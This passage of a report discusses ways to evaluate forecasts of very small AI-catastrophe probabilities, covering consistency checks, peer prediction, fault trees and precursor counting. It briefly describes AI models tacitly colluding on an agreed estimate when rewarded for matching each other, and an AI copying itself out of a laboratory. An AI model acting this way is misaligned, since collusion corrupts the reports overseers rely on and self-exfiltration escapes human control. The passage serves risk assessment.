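Highly skilled systems can also contradict themselves. The same researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, on positions with only one legal move. Playing a forced move should not change the evaluation, but on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), it changed by more than 0.25 in about 0.05% of 400,000 positions. In another chess test, a program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A check that uses only a few dozen questions about catastrophes could easily miss errors that rare.

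Whether consistency predicts accuracy is a separate matter, which Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied with ten checks on eight models, most of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For an event and its opposite, let *a* be the stated probability of the event and *b* the probability implied by the answer about its opposite. The guaranteed profit is

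−2 ln( √(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) ).

Paleka and colleagues counted a failure when a trader could make a profit of at least 0.01 from a forecaster's inconsistent answers, which is roughly the profit available if she gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. This threshold is very lenient for probabilities near zero. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe 0.01% and its absence 99.9%, her second answer implies a risk ten times her first, but the profit is only 0.0005. She would not fail until her second answer implied a risk of about 1.2%, or 120 times her first.

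The table shows how strongly the size of the contradictions correlated with the Brier score. A high positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(*A*)P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposites add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Nesting: P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) if *A* implies *B* | 0.51 | 0.21 |
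| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well, but nesting and total probability, the rules that apply most directly to AIRO's figures, were much weaker predictors. Some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability, since errors on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38.

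More recent models are more consistent on similar problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log that pointed to one of three faults. In separate sessions, each model stated the overall probability of an event, the probability of each fault, and the probability of the event given each fault. The overall probabilities stated by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from those calculated from their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Within every model, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62).

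Part of that link is arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap does not show which one is wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct and combined answers conflicted, the direct answer was usually worse, while for DeepSeek V4-Pro the combined answer was worse on average.

Potash kept the true probabilities between 10% and 90%, because a model can trivially pass such a test when every probability is close to zero. The gaps averaged 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent model. No experiment described here has tested whether gaps near 0.01% are the same size, but if they are, they would change an estimate by only about 8% or 45%, far less than a tenfold error.

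Contradictions remain common on real forecasting questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it ForecastBench questions, their opposites and other related questions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should total 100 percent, but the root-mean-square error in that total was about 22 percentage points. For lists of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the error was about 47 points.

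They then compared several ways of removing the contradictions. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Another language model, without special training, also made the answers fully consistent but worsened the score by 4%. A model that was trained on resolved questions and could read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. The most accurate method therefore left some inconsistency and needed known outcomes for training.

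AIRO updates its estimates every week, so its models also have to respond sensibly to news. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models moved their estimates in the right direction as the evidence grew stronger. The models moved them the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases, but rated a combination of two events more likely than one of them alone in only 0% to 10%. A small weekly change in AIRO's figures may therefore be unjustified.

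*From Prompts to Posteriors* distinguishes questions asked in separate chats from questions asked together, and treats asking them together as a weaker test of consistency. A model with its 2030 estimate in context when it produces one for 2050 can easily put the two in the right order, even if its estimates of the risk are not otherwise coherent.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

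A forecaster can pass many coherence checks with a few careless but consistent numbers, so these checks give her no reason to do research. Peer-prediction methods give her a reason by comparing her answers with other people's.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully does best by studying it herself and reporting what she finds. The organizer can pay her the next day, even for a question about 2100.

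In their model, a forecaster cares about the truth *θ* as well as the prize. She reports *f* to maximize

−*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *m*)² − cost of effort,

where *m* is the average of the others' reports, *α* measures how much she cares about the truth, and *π* is the size of the prize. Her best report is a weighted average of her expectations of the two targets:

*f* = (*α*E[*θ*] + *π*E[*m*]) / (*α* + *π*).

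If everyone receives independent, unbiased information, both expectations equal her own best guess, so she reports it honestly. But if she knows that the others' reports are too high by *b*, her best report is too high by *bπ*/(*α* + *π*). A larger prize makes her work harder, but it also makes her follow a known error more closely.

This method has an advantage for tiny probabilities because the target is another team's estimate rather than a yes-or-no outcome. An organizer could therefore score the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. Predicting 0.1% when the other team says 0.01% would then receive the same penalty as predicting 10% when it says 1%.

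Forecasters might also agree on an answer that needs no work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling, and in each case nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, only the 500 million answer remains stable. The researchers therefore recommend recruiting people with strong track records, keeping team membership anonymous and requiring written reasoning.

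In one experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. Median errors were nearly identical in the first two groups (−0.53 and −0.52 standard deviations, where lower is better) and lower than in the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

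The experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophes than it looks, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, which tied the target to real outcomes. It does not show what happens when two teams have only each other to match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) similarly observes that the setup was closer to a method in which forecasters aim at an outside estimate. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody could observe those effects directly, so the study demonstrates the procedure but does not prove its accuracy.

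Other peer-prediction methods reward different behavior:

- **Output agreement** pays two people according to how close their answers are. Research by Waggoner and Chen shows that it draws out what both already know and know that they share, so a forecaster with an unusual argument has reason to leave it out.
- **Bayesian truth serum**, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of forecasters say that the annual risk exceeds 0.1%, but the average prediction was 15%. Each of them earns ln(30/15), or 0.69, while those who chose the other answer earn ln(70/85), or −0.19. With enough honest participants who share the same starting assumptions, honesty is the best strategy, because people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement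 with it than others do.
- **Choice matching** also asks for an answer and a prediction of everyone's answers. A person's score depends partly on how well others who chose the same answer made their predictions, which gives her a reason to join the group she really belongs to.

All three can encourage honesty, but an honest majority can still be wrong.

### People who predicted others' views well

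The 2022 existential risk tournament used peer prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

This could mean that people who understand the arguments on both sides tend to conclude that the risk is low. A simpler explanation is that superforecasters made up more than half of the participants and mostly gave low estimates, so someone who shared their view and assumed that others did too would have predicted many forecasts well without knowing anything special about AI or pandemics. The participants most worried about AI did expect other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were, but this does not show that they were wrong about the risk.

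There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The tournament's resolved questions give a reason for caution, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress even more than experts had. Karger and colleagues themselves call such measures imperfect proxies, and would trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real outcomes.

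### When the forecasters are AI models

Organizers could easily use reciprocal scoring with AI models, for example by asking Claude Fable 5.2 to predict GPT-6.2 Astra's estimate. But the method assumes that forecasters have independent information, and models trained on much of the same text may not. If published estimates have pushed the models toward the same wrong number, each will predict the others' estimates well and score highly.

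Agreement between models is stronger evidence if they reached their answers independently. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering about 0.01% if that is the right estimate, and a 30% chance of giving the same answer if the right estimate is 0.1%. One such answer favors 0.01% over 0.1% by 2.7 to 1. If four independent models gave it, the evidence would be 51 to 1, but if all four got it from the same published figure, it would still be 2.7 to 1. We can't tell from the close agreement among Kauk's 241 models whether their answers were independent.

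Training models to match each other would add another danger. A model may have no incentive to be accurate beyond its reward (*α* = 0 in the formula above), in which case its best report is whatever it predicts the others will report. Models could then settle on an easy number such as 0.01% without communicating, like Anna, Bob and Charlie all saying zero. Researchers could look for this in simulated worlds by checking whether the reward moves the models' estimates toward the truth or only toward each other.

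Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. At AIRO's launch, Opus 5's estimate for 2050 was at most a third of any other model's. If the models had the same evidence, at least one had misjudged it by a factor of about 1.7 or more, because any value is at least that far from one of two estimates that differ threefold. Agreement doesn't show that estimates are accurate. Four models that had learned the same estimates, ten times too low at every horizon, could still order their figures correctly across horizons, give conditional forecasts that add up and predict each other's answers perfectly. Coherence tests can detect estimates that contradict each other, and peer prediction can identify a forecaster who misjudges her peers, but neither can confirm that a risk is 0.01% rather than 0.1%.

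## Breaking a catastrophe into steps that can be counted

An evaluator who cannot grade a 0.01% estimate can still ask the forecaster how the catastrophe would happen. It would probably take several failures in a row, some of which occur often enough to count. A precursor event is a smaller or earlier event on the path to a catastrophe, such as a nuclear plant losing its outside power supply.

### Event trees and fault trees

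An event tree begins with one thing going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. A fault tree works backward from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

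The probability of a three-step path through an event tree is

P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*).

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. In a fault tree, the probabilities of failures that must occur together are multiplied in the same way. If either of two failures, *A* or *B*, is enough, the probability that at least one occurs is P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

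Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that someone will attempt a mass-casualty attack with AI's help next year, a 5% chance that such an attempt will succeed, and a 2% chance that a successful attack will grow into a global catastrophe. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.01%, the same as AIRO's estimate. The method is appealing because investigators can count attempts and successes, and because scoring rules work much better at 10% than at 0.01%. The last step has never happened, so the 2% remains a judgment.

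Errors in the steps multiply too. If each of the three probabilities is half what it should be, their product is an eighth of the right answer, so a true risk of 0.08% is estimated as 0.01%. If each is instead too high or too low by a factor of two at random, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3.

Forecasters make a different mistake when they multiply average probabilities instead of conditional ones. Suppose defenses are poor one year in ten. In those years, 32% of attempts succeed and 11% of successful attacks become catastrophes. In other years, the figures are 2% and 1%. The averages across years are still 5% and 2%. But because most successful attacks happen in the bad years, a successful attack has a 7.4% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The overall risk is therefore 0.037%, nearly four times the simple product.

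A tree also covers only the paths that someone has thought of. Four more paths, each as likely as the first, would bring the total risk to about 0.05%. Errors in the steps can raise or lower the estimate, but leaving out a path can only lower it.

### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power is a good test of the method because engineers have applied it to reactors for about fifty years and serious accidents have happened. They usually calculate the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents, in each year of a reactor's operation, that damage the fuel badly enough to endanger the public if radioactive material escapes. International guidelines recommend at most one such accident per 10,000 years of operation for a reactor at an old plant, and one per 100,000 years at a new one.

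*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) compared such figures with the accident record. At a frequency of 1 core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the world's 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.15 accidents on average. Five had occurred: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

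The three Fukushima reactors failed from a common cause, so a fairer test counts them as one accident. The chance of three or more independent accidents would have been 0.05% if the frequency was 1 in 100,000, and 19% if it was 1 in 10,000. The record rules out 1 in 100,000 as an average for all reactors to date, but is compatible with 1 in 10,000. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, also concluded that the record contradicts the industry's calculations. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimated that the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion had been underestimated by a factor of about 100.

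In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) at the NRC object to such comparisons because they treat very different plants as identical and ignore decades of improvements. Published estimates of the observed frequency range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, partly because researchers counted between 3 and 11 accidents. Siu and colleagues still accept that a large gap between modelled and observed frequencies should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

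Many of the individual inputs seem to have been reasonable. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates assumed for components generally agreed with operating experience, and that experts' early guesses about how often accidents begin were too high. The error may therefore lie in how the calculations combined the steps, or in what they left out. Wortman, Kee and Kannan argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) that the results are too low because the calculations cannot represent dependence between the event that starts an accident and the protections against it.

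Fukushima is an example of such dependence. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Suppose a plant has two generators, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If they fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. If a flood also disables both in 0.1% of cases, both fail 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often.

### Counting near misses

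The NRC began a program to study accident precursors in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For each worrying event, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. Reyes explains in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* that an event counts as a precursor if that chance, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million.

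U.S. nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). An earlier NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade. The last "significant" one, meaning an event with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, was in 2002, when inspectors found several problems at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

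Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the core damage frequency:

frequency ≈ Σ (chance that precursor *i* would have led to core damage) / reactor-years.

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without a core melt but have eleven precursors. Ten of these each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a melt, and one had a 1 in 100 chance. The chances sum to 0.011, and dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives an estimate of 1.1 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, though ten-elevenths of that estimate comes from the single 1 in 100 event.

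Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the frequency of core damage at American plants fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. The NRC had estimated it at 0.23% a year for 1969 to 1979. Estimates for recent years are below 1 in 10,000 a year, which agrees with the industry's current calculations. A handful of core-damage accidents would have been too few to show this improvement.

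The agreement is partly circular, because the chance assigned to each precursor comes from the same kind of model. Those models are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not cover 30% of the precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. If the missing events were as dangerous as the others, including them would raise the estimate by a factor of only 1.4. But plants may be least prepared for the events that nobody modeled.

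### The Space Shuttle

Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a single flight differed by a factor of a thousand. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported figures of about 1 in 100,000 from managers and 1 in 100 from working engineers. Over the whole program, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The probability of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers'.

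In 2011, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of past flights using what they had learned since. They estimated it at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers' figure was probably too low for the early years.

Both accidents had precursors. Hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, and insulating foam had often struck the Shuttle before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Managers took each safe return as evidence that the problem was tolerable. The NRC's method avoids this mistake because every near miss adds to the estimated risk.

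### Chains for AI risk

AI is harder to model than a reactor. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) add in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most published estimates stop at measuring what AI can do, which is only the first step on a path to harm. They also find that attempts to quantify risk tend to neglect how the steps depend on each other.

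*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains one of the more complete chains, for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. It combines six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths if an epidemic takes off. The central estimate is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks, the estimate rises to 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75%. The top of the range is 70 times the bottom in the first case and 85 times in the second. The chain also doesn't extend to a global catastrophe of 800 million deaths, because its range for deaths ends at 10 million.

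*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

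The experts also thought safeguards could offset most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

A later study tested another step in the chain by measuring how many of 153 novices completed three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results.

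| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters therefore overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, while the earlier group had underestimated how soon it would pass the troubleshooting test. Success on a test did not predict well how much AI would help novices in practice, at least with the models of mid-2025.

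After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said what their estimate would be if 25% of the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, compared with 5% of those without it, and the median rose to 0.7%.

Such promises may not predict what forecasters will do. In the first study, experts said that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI had passed it before Parry and colleagues ran their survey, but the median in that survey was still 0.3%. This does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the two groups had different members and the second survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. A researcher could check for inconsistency by asking the original experts again.

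### Finding informative early questions

A question about an early step is useful only if its answer would change the estimate for the catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 highly skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

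A question's "value of information" depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and some warning sign a 10% chance. The sign would raise her extinction estimate to 5.5%, and its absence would lower it to 0.5%, so the question of whether it will appear is worth asking. Asking about a sign that would raise her estimate to 50% but has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing is worth much less, because the sign will almost certainly not appear and its absence would barely change her estimate.

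Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites. These values come from eight people's guesses about their own future reactions.

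The most informative questions also differ from person to person. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI would learn most from questions about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Skeptics would learn most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

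### Simulated experts

A detailed chain needs hundreds of estimates, and experts are slow and expensive, so SaferAI, a nonprofit, has tried using language models instead. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and calculates the chance of success as a product of conditional probabilities. For one model, of ransomware attacks, nine human experts each had to give 50 estimates in two rounds. The researchers then gave the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different experts.

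The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, although according to the prompt the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) checked simulated panels against known answers. Two leading models estimated how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity tests, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Errors that size matter little for a step with a 50% chance but could double the estimate for a step with a 5% chance. The panelists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

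Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study and found that most panelists had confused a conditional quantity with an unconditional one. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. When asked about the size of a payment, four of the five panelists in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. Clearer wording fixed the problem. In a chain of estimates, someone who made this mistake would multiply by the 30% twice.

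Asking one model to play different experts added little diversity to its answers. After a round of discussion, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model should therefore count as little more than one expert.

### From incidents to a catastrophe

An evaluator could also use precursor events to grade an AI forecaster. She would ask it how many AI-caused incidents to expect each year at several levels of severity, such as at least 5, 50 and 5,000 deaths. She would score its forecasts for the lower levels as results came in, then check whether its estimate for a global catastrophe fits the pattern at those levels.

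The simplest pattern is a power law, in which the number of incidents falls by a constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold:

rate of incidents with at least *x* deaths = rate with at least *x*₀ deaths × (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*α*).

A catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 16 million times as large as an incident that kills 50. If *α* is 0.5, it is 4,000 times as rare. AIRO's estimate of 0.01% a year would then imply 0.4 incidents a year with at least 50 deaths, or two in five years. A rival's estimate of 0.1% a year would imply 20 in five years. The evaluator could tell the two estimates apart in far less than 4,500 years.

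The answer is very sensitive to *α*, as the table shows for a world with 0.4 such incidents a year.

| *α* | Implied annual probability of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.053% |
| 0.5 | 0.010% |
| 0.6 | 0.0019% |

The standard error of *α* is about *α*/√*n* for *n* incidents, so if *α* is 0.5, measuring it to within 0.1 takes about 25 incidents. At 0.4 incidents a year, that would take more than 60 years. Counting financial losses instead of deaths would help, because smaller losses are more common. With the same *α*, lowering the threshold a hundredfold gives ten times as many incidents.

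Forecasts can fail this test before any incident happens. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 62% chance to an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which corresponds to about one expected event. With an *α* of 0.5, the chance of a global catastrophe by then would be about 0.024%, but the experts gave 1% to 5%, 40 to 200 times as high. Either they expect a catastrophe to follow a different pattern from smaller disasters, or their estimates are inconsistent.

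The worst disasters may not be larger versions of small ones, which is the main objection to extrapolating. We learn little about whether an AI system could escape human control from chatbots that give fatal medical advice. Statisticians call a disaster far larger than the smaller ones would suggest a "dragon king". Physics links the frequency of small and large asteroids, but nobody has a similar theory for AI disasters.

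The system also changes as people learn from incidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) describes how major nuclear accidents led to new simulators, emergency instructions and cooling designs, so each accident happened at a plant somewhat different from the last. Small AI incidents could similarly lead to new safeguards. The extrapolation would then be too high if the safeguards prevented larger incidents, and too low if they stopped only small ones.

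Precursor analysis can partly avoid the objection, because it need not measure incidents by their size. The NRC counts events that harmed nobody and weights each by how close it came to core damage. During the 2011 tsunami, the Fukushima Daini plant kept one of its four outside power lines, and its operators prevented an accident. Precursor analysis counts this as a serious near miss, although it would add nothing to a death toll. An AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory and was caught within an hour would count in the same way.

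If a forecaster's estimate lies far above the extrapolated line, an evaluator could also ask her to describe the different mechanism she has in mind and its early signs. McCaslin and colleagues' interviews show how to turn such signs into questions that resolve within a few years, so the evaluator could score her forecasts of them. The evaluator still couldn't score her estimate of how often those signs would end in catastrophe, and no tested model exists for calculating that probability from an AI near miss.
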